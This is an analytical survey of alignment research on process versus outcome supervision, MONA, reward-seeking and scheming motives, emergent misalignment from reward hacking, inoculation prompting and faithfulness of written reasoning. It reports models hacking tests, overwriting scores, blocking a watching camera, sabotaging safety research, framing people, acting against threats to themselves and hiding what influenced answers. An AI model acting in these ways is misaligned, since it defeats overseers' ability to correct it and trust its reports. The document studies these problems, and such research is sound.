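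In *process supervision*, people or models score each step of a solution. *Outcome supervision* scores only the final answer. Uesato and colleagues compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren. Both methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and outcome supervision needed less human labelling. But to get reliably correct steps, they needed either human feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with correct answers, their best system reduced reasoning errors to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier results.

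A company that wants only correct answers to simple problems may have little reason to pay for step-by-step labels, but a teacher who wants to show her pupils the working has a much better reason.

Lightman and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and used them to train a model to score solutions. For each of 500 competition-style problems, a language model produced 1,860 solutions and the scoring model picked one. It picked a solution with the correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained on final answers. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that controlled for differences in the training data.

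One reason is that a wrong final answer does not show where the mistake was. If only the 14th step of a 20-step solution is wrong, outcome supervision marks down the 19 good steps too. It also gives full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. Although current models easily solve both sets of problems, these old experiments show that scoring conduct can improve results as well as reasoning.

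Yuan and colleagues later used step scoring to train a model, not only to choose among its answers. A second model scored each solution against a marking scheme written for that problem. Training with these scores reduced miracle steps by 71%. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the share that the model could solve with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The test is small and measures something close to what the training rewarded, so the result is better evidence that the method works as designed than that it makes models better at mathematics in general.

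Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, treats scoring only the finished product as a special case of scoring the whole record of how a system produced it. An evaluator who has the whole record can still give most of the marks for the result and deduct some for how the system got it.

### Approving a step before seeing where it leads

Scoring steps does not by itself stop an agent from setting up a later exploit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that helped earn it. A first step that looks harmless can therefore become more common because it makes a later exploit possible.

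Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this in *MONA* (2025), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An evaluator scores each step by how promising it seems, considering the future as well as she can. Training reinforces the step according to that score alone, without counting later rewards, so it gives the agent no reason to prepare an exploit unless the evaluator approves of the preparation.

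In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator gives 0.8 to thorough tests and 0.6 to trivial ones, and that the program passes thorough tests half the time and trivial ones always. Ordinary training adds the rewards from the two stages, so the total is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for thorough tests and 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 for trivial ones, and the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the tests is only the evaluator's 0.8 or 0.6, so the model learns to write thorough ones. The experiment showed this pattern. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera that was watching it under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

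For this to work, the evaluator only had to score the better first step slightly higher, whether or not she noticed the exploit. But MONA does not prevent an exploit that fits within a single step, such as a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected output. It also depends on how well the evaluator can tell which steps are promising. If trivial tests looked better to her than thorough ones in the example, MONA too would teach the model to write trivial tests.

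### The case against scoring conduct

The strongest reason to score outcomes is that the evaluator may not know how to achieve them. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. If she scored the agent's steps instead, she would have to recognise a good step towards a cure. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. An evaluator with their knowledge who scored each move might well have trained the program not to play it.

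This problem gets worse as the work gets longer. A reviewer who recognises a sound step 98% of the time will approve every step of a sound 50-step proof only 36% of the time, if her mistakes are independent. An agent that needs her approval at each step will learn to stick to arguments she finds familiar. That may be acceptable in accountancy, where people generally know what good practice is, but it would be a serious drawback in a field where nobody does.

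Approval of a step is also an imperfect measure of its quality, so an agent trained to get approval can learn to write steps that merely look good. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained mainly with automatic checks of its final answers. Its developers tried a model that scored individual steps but gave it up. They reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and that using a learned judge of steps led to reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues had better results with a marking scheme for each problem, but someone has to write each scheme, which is much easier for a competition problem with a known solution than for an open question.

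Scoring conduct avoids the gaps in an evaluator's measure of results, but her measure of conduct has gaps too, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument still applies. If she can check a proof's layout and grammar more easily than its central idea, rewarding what she can check may draw effort away from the idea.

The two methods can sometimes correct each other. A laboratory could use its best judgment to approve experiments in advance, and if one kind keeps failing, it should become more sceptical of that kind. But if the laboratory uses the results to update its approvals automatically and keeps training the agent on the new scores, an agent that can tamper with the results can raise the future approval of its own tampering. This restores the incentive that MONA removed, though more slowly. A person who asks why the results were good before changing her approvals can prevent some of this, if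 she can understand the answer.

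## How training on results leaves the motive open

An evaluator who scores every result and every step correctly still scores only what an agent does. Suppose a company trains a coding system by rewarding programs that pass tests. One system might write good programs out of something like a programmer's habits. A second might write them to get a high score, and a third because it expects good work to lead to its release, after which it can pursue some other aim. If all three write the same programs, they get the same rewards, just as Kant's selfish shopkeeper gets the same business as an honest one.

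Suppose the company starts with many versions of the system, of which 60% work from habit, 30% for the score and 10% for release. In each round it copies every version in proportion to its reward. A motive with share *p* and reward *w* has share *pw*/*W* in the next round, where *W* is the average reward. If all three motives receive the same reward, *w* equals *W*, and the shares are still 60, 30 and 10 after a thousand rounds. But if habit receives 1% less than the other two, its share falls from 60% to about 1% within 500 rounds. Selection cannot separate motives that produce exactly the same behaviour, but small differences in behaviour can greatly change their shares.

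Real training usually adjusts one network instead of breeding copies. In *policy-gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, a reward makes the actions that led to it more likely. The reward still does not depend on the motive, but the adjustment changes the network's internal workings, so what was happening inside the network when it acted may affect what it learns.

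### The behavioral selection model

The *behavioral selection model* predicts an AI system's motives by asking which ones would cause training to keep them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, summarises the model and extends it. The model divides a system into *cognitive patterns*, meaning pieces of internal processing that influence what it does, and draws a causal graph of what follows from their actions. For the coding system, a simplified graph would be a single chain:

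pattern → program → tests pass → reward → training strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the released system → long-term consequences

A pattern could aim at any of the later items in this chain. The model includes three families of motive that can each lead to the behaviour training favours most.

| Family | What it aims at | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or being selected, for its own sake | Good scores are the aim, or the way to be selected |
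| Schemers | Something that comes after selection, such as long-term power | Selection is a means to it |
| Kludges | A patchwork of things that come before reward, such as passing tests or pleasing the user | These things usually earn reward |

A system that began with narrow drives and came to seek reward itself would resemble the people Martineau described, whose primary springs of action had given rise to secondary ones.

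All three would write sound programs when training rewarded that, and cheat when it rewarded cheating more. They would differ more once training ended. A patchwork of drives would probably keep doing what had worked, including bad habits such as writing programs that detect the tests. It might do serious damage in an unfamiliar situation, but it is unlikely to carry out a competent plan to seize power, because none of its drives aims at that.

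A reward-seeker's behavior is harder to predict when nobody is giving out rewards. Redwood Research suggests that it might act as though training were still going on. A system that slacked off whenever it wrongly thought training was over would have scored worse, so training should have removed that tendency. But this pressure may be weak if nothing in training looked as real as actual use does. Developers might also continue training after release, in which case the reward-seeker would keep doing good work until it found an easier way to get the reward, such as a bug that let it overwrite its own score.

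The danger depends partly on how long the system must wait for its reward. If the reward comes after one short task, the system has little time to do anything drastic. If the system treats a year of work as a single task with a reward at the end, taking control of the people who give the reward could be a good way to get it.

A schemer would have less reason to reveal itself over a small prize. It would work well while people could still retrain it, and might later disable their oversight or interfere with the training of later systems. Redwood Research describes a fitness-seeker that would be almost as hard to notice, because it wants to be the system that people use and will give up reward for that. If developers keep removing systems that visibly chase reward, they may select for this kind, and looking well behaved would then be a poor proxy for being well behaved.

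### Why one motive might win a tie

When several motives earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one a model learns. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs an extra thought, roughly "do well now because it will help later, and stop if it no longer helps". Training never uses the second half of that thought, so it may fade. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have an advantage over a patchwork of motives, because every training task strengthens a single aim that applies to all of them.

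A toy model makes this last advantage easier to see. Suppose a system reasons about its reward on a share *p* of its attempts at a task. It earns *a* on average when it does so and *b* when it relies on skill at that particular task, so its expected reward is

*R* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose *p* is a logistic function of an adjustable number *z*, and *b* is a logistic function of another, *v*. A logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training changes each adjustable number in proportion to the slope of *R* with respect to it, which is *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) for *z* and (1 − *p*)*b*(1 − *b*) for *v*. If *p* = 0.01, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, the slopes are 0.00198 and 0.2376, so training changes *v*, which controls the particular skill, 120 times as fast as *z*. The particular skill may catch up with *a* before reasoning about reward becomes common, and once *a* =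 *b*, training stops changing *z*.

Now suppose the system trains on 120 such tasks. If reasoning about reward carries over from each task to all the others and the particular skills do not, the pushes on *z* add up, and *z* moves as fast as the skill at each task. So varied training could favour a general motive that a single task would not. But this assumption is rather generous to reward-seeking, because arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and a system can be good at arithmetic without thinking about its reward.

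The behavioral selection model also leaves out a lot, as its author acknowledges. It does not cover the effects of a system reflecting on its own motives, though he thinks such reflection might be the main cause of those motives. It omits many of the ways a motive might first arise. It also leaves out culture, which explains much of what people want today and could matter for AI systems that share memories, exchange messages and keep learning after release. Redwood Research suspects that a wish for reward would not survive much reflection, partly because it is unclear what "reward" would mean to a system that controlled the whole reward process.

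These are large omissions for a model meant to predict behaviour after training. They do not affect the claim that identical behaviour earns identical rewards, but they mean that the motive training produced may not be the one that drives behaviour a year later.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* discusses a dispute between the AI researcher Alex Turner and the writer Gwern about whether a system trained to get reward must want reward. Turner argued that "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that policy-gradient training will not in general produce systems whose main aim is reward.

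In Turner's example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was just doing internally, such as recognising a can and deciding to reach for it. Turner asks why the robot would try to seize the button once it learns that the button has this effect. Its choices come from drives concerned with rubbish, and pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin. If it can think ahead, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons.

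He counts a system as a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can do only one. Ruth faced a similar choice between feeding the housebound man and hearing a false report that he had eaten.

Turner's opponents could reply that training selects for reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. He answers with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. They want food, sex, friends and the welfare of their children, and many use contraception. So a process that selects for something need not produce agents that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward for reaching a goal that is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

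The comparison refutes the general inference, but one counterexample doesn't show how often selection produces agents that seek what it selects for. An important difference between the two cases is that our ancestors knew nothing about genes and so had no desire to spread them that evolution could strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this point and no longer relies on his 2022 argument that a system would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

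People whose ancestors were selected for the same behaviour now differ widely in how much they want status, children or risk, and in a modern city they can act on those differences. If trained systems are similar, we should expect them to behave in surprising ways after release, even if none of them wants reward.

Gwern objected to Turner's main argument, saying that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearest for a system that predicts the reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Turner restricts his claim mainly to methods that do not plan in this way. But methods that plan are hard to separate from those that don't, because a capable enough network might learn to plan without being designed to. Others have argued that more capable systems are more likely to learn to aim for reward, because that aim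 fits the widest range of training tasks. This is roughly what happened in the toy model with 120 tasks.

Turner is right that training a system on reward does not by definition make reward its goal. Whether it does so in practice depends on the system and the training, and reward hacking does not settle the question. A model that writes a program to recognise the tests has found an unintended way to do well at the task, which is different from overwriting the score. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards chances to alter its own reward, the model altered it in far fewer than 1% of trials. This counts against a strong general wish for reward, but a system could also seek reward without tampering with it, by doing whatever scores best.

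The model's own words don't settle what its motive is either. If it writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this", it might want the reward for its own sake, but it might also be treating reward as a means to something else, imitating stories about AI, or speaking loosely about doing well. Redwood Research thinks there are signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models.

### An experiment with perfect labels

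In 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to cheat even if they never rewarded a cheating answer. People often assume that a model cheats after training because someone rewarded it for cheating by mistake. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, coding problems that each came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack.

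The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and said it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of the model's answers contained hacks, according to another model acting as judge. They then built a training set with no hacks by sampling ten answers to each problem, selecting non-hacks, filtering out any remaining hacks and inspecting the results by hand. Finally, they removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking and trained the model on these honest answers.

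The retrained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the encouraging prompt left in. When the researchers trained on the same honest answers but kept the encouraging prompt, hacking fell, as expected.

They attributed this to the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. In about 50% of these traces the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one problem the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered working around the faulty test but wrote a correct program. An evaluator who looked only at the program would give it full marks, and training on that grade would also strengthen the thought about working around the test.

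Part of the effect might have come from hidden patterns in the data that only a closely related model could pick up. To check this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the honest answers from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot. In every model, though, training without the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than training with it. This transfer across models suggests that the visible reasoning caused part of the effect.

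The mixed results also make sense if the effect depends on how often a model hacks before training. A model that rarely thinks about the tests can learn to do so from these traces, while one that already hacks most of the time may have more to learn from the honest endings.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The final training set had only 146 examples, all from one kind of coding problem. The researchers found two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and there could have been others, though they saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. They trained the model to imitate a fixed set of answers and did not use reinforcement learning. They also said this effect was almost certainly not why leading models hack.

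The most important missing comparison is training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the written thoughts could not be the explanation. If it did not, that would support the researchers' account, but it would not show that the model had acquired a motive. Developers already knew they could train a model on answers written under a special prompt, remove the prompt, and get a model that behaves as though the prompt were still there. The model may only have learned to write more about tests, and a program that follows such remarks is more likely to be a hack.

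The experiment shows that scoring outcomes perfectly is not enough to control what a model learns from them. Some who discussed it also took it as evidence that training strengthens the reasons for an act as well as the act, which goes slightly too far. Training makes the written reasoning more likely, but through whatever internal change is easiest, and that change need not involve the process that first produced the reasoning.

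### When cheating at tests spreads

The model in that experiment learned to cheat at the same kind of problem it had trained on, but narrow misbehaviour can spread much further. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then lied, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

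In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, taught models ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheating worked. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. The training had not rewarded any of these other behaviours.

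Further training on people's ratings of ordinary conversations seemed to fix the problem in conversation. But up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained on some tests in which the model had to carry out tasks (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the models' instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this training. The models still cheated, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic now uses this method, called *inoculation prompting*, to train its Claude models.

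MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to what the model learned from human writing before reinforcement learning. In most of what people write, those who cheat on tests are also untrustworthy in other ways, so a model rewarded for cheating may become untrustworthy in those ways too. If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it is no longer a sign of an untrustworthy character.

### Attempts to repeat the result

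Outside researchers cannot inspect Anthropic's training tasks or train its models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In one version, they described three hacks to the models and told the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that mentioned the hacks.

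When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. When they had only the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The misalignment that followed was inconsistent. Averaged over six tests, the most misaligned models in the prompt version misbehaved between 4.0% and 6.4% of the time. Among the models that learned to cheat from documents, the range was 5.7% to 12.8%.

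One test accounts for most of the 12.8%. In it, a model that assists a trading firm learns that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has a chance to frame somebody. The Olmo model framed somebody 65% of the time, but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of cases on any other test. An average can therefore hide a specific problem or make it look general.

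The institute also found that the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened at Anthropic. Its results on inoculation were unclear. Golechha and colleagues trained one small Olmo model six times, with a different sentence about cheating each time, and the highest misalignment on two of the tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. Because they ran each sentence only once, it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the result was due to chance. They had also changed the scoring, because the original tests sometimes counted gibberish or a reply to a misread question as misaligned.

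Jose and Stastny got a clearer result from a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. They trained the model five times for each condition and combined ten measures of misalignment into a score between 0 and 1. The models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

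They then tried to give the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards they ran the reinforcement learning with no permission in the prompt. The documents led the model to describe hacking favourably, defend this view in debate and approve of its own hacks. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

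Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment even as they changed its stated opinion. A second experiment supports the idea that associations matter. They trained the model on documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge acts by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it gave more consequentialist arguments when answering moral questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Invented documents could apparently create a new association but not undo an old one. However, Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a bigger or better set of documents might have undone the old association.

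Some evidence supports that possibility. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also put the inoculation into an earlier stage of training, but tested it on models that later learned to give risky advice. Misalignment fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions similar to the training data and from 0.41 to 0.17 on other questions. An ordinary inoculation prompt reduced misalignment more on the first kind of question and about as much on the second.

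### Why a change of prompt might work

Permission may matter because of what it means, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt itself draws out the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate flawed examples, such as code that works only on the given tests, while explicitly asking for the flaw. The models were then less likely to show the flaw when nobody asked for it. Prompts that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection when used during training.

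This fits the idea that a model learns less from what it already predicts. Suppose a model can either hack or not, and training shows it a hack. In the standard method, the push towards hacking is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave the hack. If *p* is 0.02 without the prompt and 0.9 with it, the prompt reduces 1 − *p* from 0.98 to 0.1. Training then puts much less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general, because the prompt already makes the hack likely.

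This cannot be the whole explanation in reinforcement learning, since the models that had permission in Jose and Stastny's experiment still learned to hack. But they might have learned to hack only when the prompt contains the sentence giving permission. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed prompt of no relevant meaning can also stop a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. This effect, which they call *conditionalization*, can suppress good traits as well as bad ones. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next reduced the effect and brought back the good trait, but also some of the bad one.

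Some of the apparent success of inoculation comes from testing the model without a sentence that was always there in training. If a dog had only ever begged in the kitchen, testing it in the garden would not show that it had lost the habit.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it the persona of Hitler when questions came in a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. They repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. Many also claimed to be Hitler after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very similar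 to it brought the persona back.

They found the same pattern without any inoculation. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

These experiments mostly trained models on fixed examples, so they may overstate the problem for Anthropic's method. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, and Anthropic's models also reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested each difference separately. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if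 it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data cut the figure from 6.3% to 3.1%. Both changes reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, and neither experiment used full reinforcement learning.

Restoring the training prompt is an obvious way to bring the behaviour back, so developers could also train the model to resist that prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested a version of this in which, after inoculation training, a model practises giving its normal answers with the inoculation prompt present. This may help with known prompts, but a developer is unlikely to think of testing less obvious ones, such as a prompt about a fishing trip.

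### Recontextualization

The perfect-labels experiment made a model worse by generating answers under a prompt that encouraged hacking, then training the model on those answers under a neutral prompt. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* changes the prompts in the opposite direction. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on that answer as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. This trains the model to behave well even when the prompt doesn't require it.

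The method left the flawed scores unchanged but still reduced four kinds of gaming: following a scoring rule even when it made the answer worse, special-casing incorrect tests, overwriting the scoring function, and flattering the user. However, in one comparison where a strong monitor was already catching misbehaviour, it lowered both the training score and the real quality of the work.

The answers that remain bad may cause a problem, because a model that hacks after being told not to may have written reasoning that justifies disobedience. If training pairs this reasoning with a more permissive prompt, the program no longer violates its instructions, but it still reinforces the excuses for disobeying. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter, and so far the method seems to help more than it harms.

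### Motive or context

The breadth of the effects suggests that these models learned a motive. Learning only how to escape a faulty test would not explain why a model framed a trader. The models also cheated both with and without permission, but what they did elsewhere depended on whether they had it. If training had taught them only the rewarded act, a sentence of permission should not have affected whether they blackmailed anyone.

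But permission also changes what the act is. A pupil who opens his textbook in an exam that allows books isn't cheating, even though he does the same thing as a pupil who is. In the terms Mill used against Davies, the two differ in intention, because only the cheat means to break the rules. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn different lessons from the same rewarded behaviour, depending on how the instructions describe it, but they don't compare two models that intended the same thing for different motives.

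The later results make it harder to attribute a single motive to the model. A cook who wanted to poison people would not usually need to hear an unrelated phrase first. If an arbitrary phrase can confine a trait to prompts that include it, and an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger that trait, the model is responding partly to familiar words and not to what they permit. We also can't rely on what the model says it believes, since the model that approved of hacking in Jose and Stastny's experiment became the most misaligned.

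A motive can depend on context. Some people are honest at home but cheat at cards, and we say they cheat because they want to win. That motive explains how they play, what they risk and when they stop. No single motive yet explains the models' behaviour under a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception on unrelated topics, which looks more like playing a bad character than pursuing any one goal.

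The patchwork fits this evidence best of the three families in the behavioral selection model. Reward-seeking does not easily explain why a model would praise Nazis in a conversation that offers no reward for it, and a competent schemer would be unlikely to reveal itself that way. But this reasoning applies only to the models that misbehaved where researchers could see it. A model that behaved well on every test could belong to any of the three families or have the motives its developers wanted.

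## How far a motive can be known

Whether a well-behaved model is really seeking reward depends partly on what we mean by a motive. On one view, a motive is an inner state that causes the act, so the selfish shopkeeper and the honest one would differ in what leads them to charge the child the same price. On another view, a motive is a pattern in what someone would do across many cases, so the selfish shopkeeper is the one who would overcharge the traveller, whatever goes through his mind.

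The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of the pattern view based on what he called the *intentional stance*, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to protect its queen. Dennett thought that if we can reliably predict a thing's behaviour this way, it really does have beliefs and desires.

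The two views usually agree, because an inner state that causes acts will also produce a pattern. They disagree when the cases that would reveal the motive are very remote. Suppose a man is honest only because he fears a God who sees everything. He never believes that he is unobserved, so he never cheats. Someone who thinks motives are inner states can say that he acts from fear, but someone who thinks they are patterns has to ask what he would do if he lost his faith. Dewey, who thought we know a character by its regular effects, would have had no evidence of this man's motive.

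### Whether the word adds anything

A sceptic might say that "the model wants a high score" only repeats that the model does things that score highly. Many odd behaviours can indeed be explained without a motive. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator to look for surprising behaviour in language models and then edit the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, which made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

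Another model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The investigator traced the model's behaviour to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", though an observer might have suspected misplaced loyalty or contempt for rules.

One can reply to the sceptic that a motive also predicts what the model will do in new cases, which a list of its past acts cannot do. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by this standard. The explanation that the input names caused the error predicts that changing them will fix it, while "the model was careless" predicts very little.

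A motive is worth mentioning only if it explains behaviour better than a list of triggers does. Suppose a system rewrites tests, hides its failed attempts and looks for information about how people will score it. "It wants to pass" explains all three and suggests what it might do next. No such motive connects the confusion over "max" and "min" with the secret help for the employee. The sceptic is therefore right about only some behaviour, and we have to look at the cases to find out which.

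### Changing what the act achieves

The most direct way to test for a motive is to change the situation so that the act no longer serves it, and see whether the act continues. Suppose a coding system has always written programs that pass their tests. Its motive may be to produce working programs or to get a high score.

| Circumstance | If it wants a working program | If it wants a high score |
|---|---|---|
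| The tests are correct and complete | Writes a working program | Writes a working program |
| One test is wrong, and only a faulty program passes | Writes a working program and fails | Writes the faulty program |
| The tests miss a bug that is tedious to fix | Fixes the bug | Leaves the bug |
| The system can have full marks without writing anything | Writes the program anyway | Takes the marks |

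Only the last three rows separate the two motives, just as only the traveller's visit separates the selfish shopkeeper from the honest one.

Systems make mistakes, so these predictions are probabilities. Suppose that when a test is wrong, a system that wants working programs writes one 90% of the time, and one that wants high scores does so 20% of the time. If we initially thought the two motives equally likely, seeing the system write a working program despite a wrong test raises the probability that it wants working programs from 50% to 82%.

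This leaves out motives that are not in the table. Suppose instead that there is a 45% chance that the system wants working programs, a 45% chance that it wants the score, and a 10% chance that it wants to be released and thinks honest work will help. If a system with this third motive also writes a working program 90% of the time, then seeing one raises the chance of the good motive to 69%, but it also raises the chance that the system is working towards its release from 10% to 15%. A working program is evidence against score-seeking and for every motive that would lead the system to do honest work.

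The result also depends on what the system believes. A score-seeker that suspects the wrong test is a trap may write the working program because it expects honesty to earn a better score. An investigator who has changed the circumstances must also make sure that the system has noticed the change and believes it is real.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) varied the situations of AI agents to find out what makes them take unauthorised actions. As in earlier experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025), agents did this more often when the situation included a conflict of goals or a threat to the AI system. We would expect this from a system that wants to preserve itself, but also from one that imitates stories in which threatened machines fight back. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the threat but making the unauthorised action useless against it. A system that wants to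 survive would then have no reason to take the action, while one that is following a familiar story might take it anyway.

Such tests have become cheap. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues tried 5 to 15 changes to a prompt and cost about one or two dollars. But they note that they studied behaviour whose causes can be isolated by editing a prompt. It is much harder to find an edit that removes a system's unspoken suspicion that someone is testing it.

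### Asking for reasons

We could also ask the agent why it acted. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by guessing at plausible reasons, much as an observer would.

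Karvonen and colleagues tested whether language models have special knowledge of their own workings. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign of such knowledge. Earlier studies had mixed results, and larger models may differ.

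Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This could be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, provided that the reasoning is what leads to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful when the prompt affects the answer *by way of* the reasoning, and breaks this into three conditions:

- The reasoning is *sufficient* if knowing it reduces our uncertainty about the answer.
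- It is *complete* if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- It is *necessary* if changing it would change the answer.

Suppose a language model is given a chemistry question with a note saying that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model would have chosen C without the note, but now it writes a page of chemistry that ends in B and never mentions the professor. Its written reasoning is incomplete because it leaves out the note, which changed the answer. If we alter the chemistry in that reasoning and the model still answers B, it didn't need the reasoning to reach its answer.

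Researchers have run many experiments of this kind. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason admitted less than 20% of the time that they had relied on a hint.

When a model seldom admits what influenced its answers, an admission is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose that hints determine half of a model's answers, and that the model admits this for 20% of those answers and never for the others. If it admits using a hint, we know the hint mattered, but if it stays silent, the chance that a hint mattered falls only from 50% to 44%. Similarly, a model that writes "I will fool the scorer" has given us good evidence of its motive, but we learn little about its motives from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

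The 20% figure will not hold everywhere. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Experiments with hints are a hard test for written reasoning because a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out. A model that has to plan over several days probably reveals more of what it is doing in its written reasoning, but it can still leave out something important.

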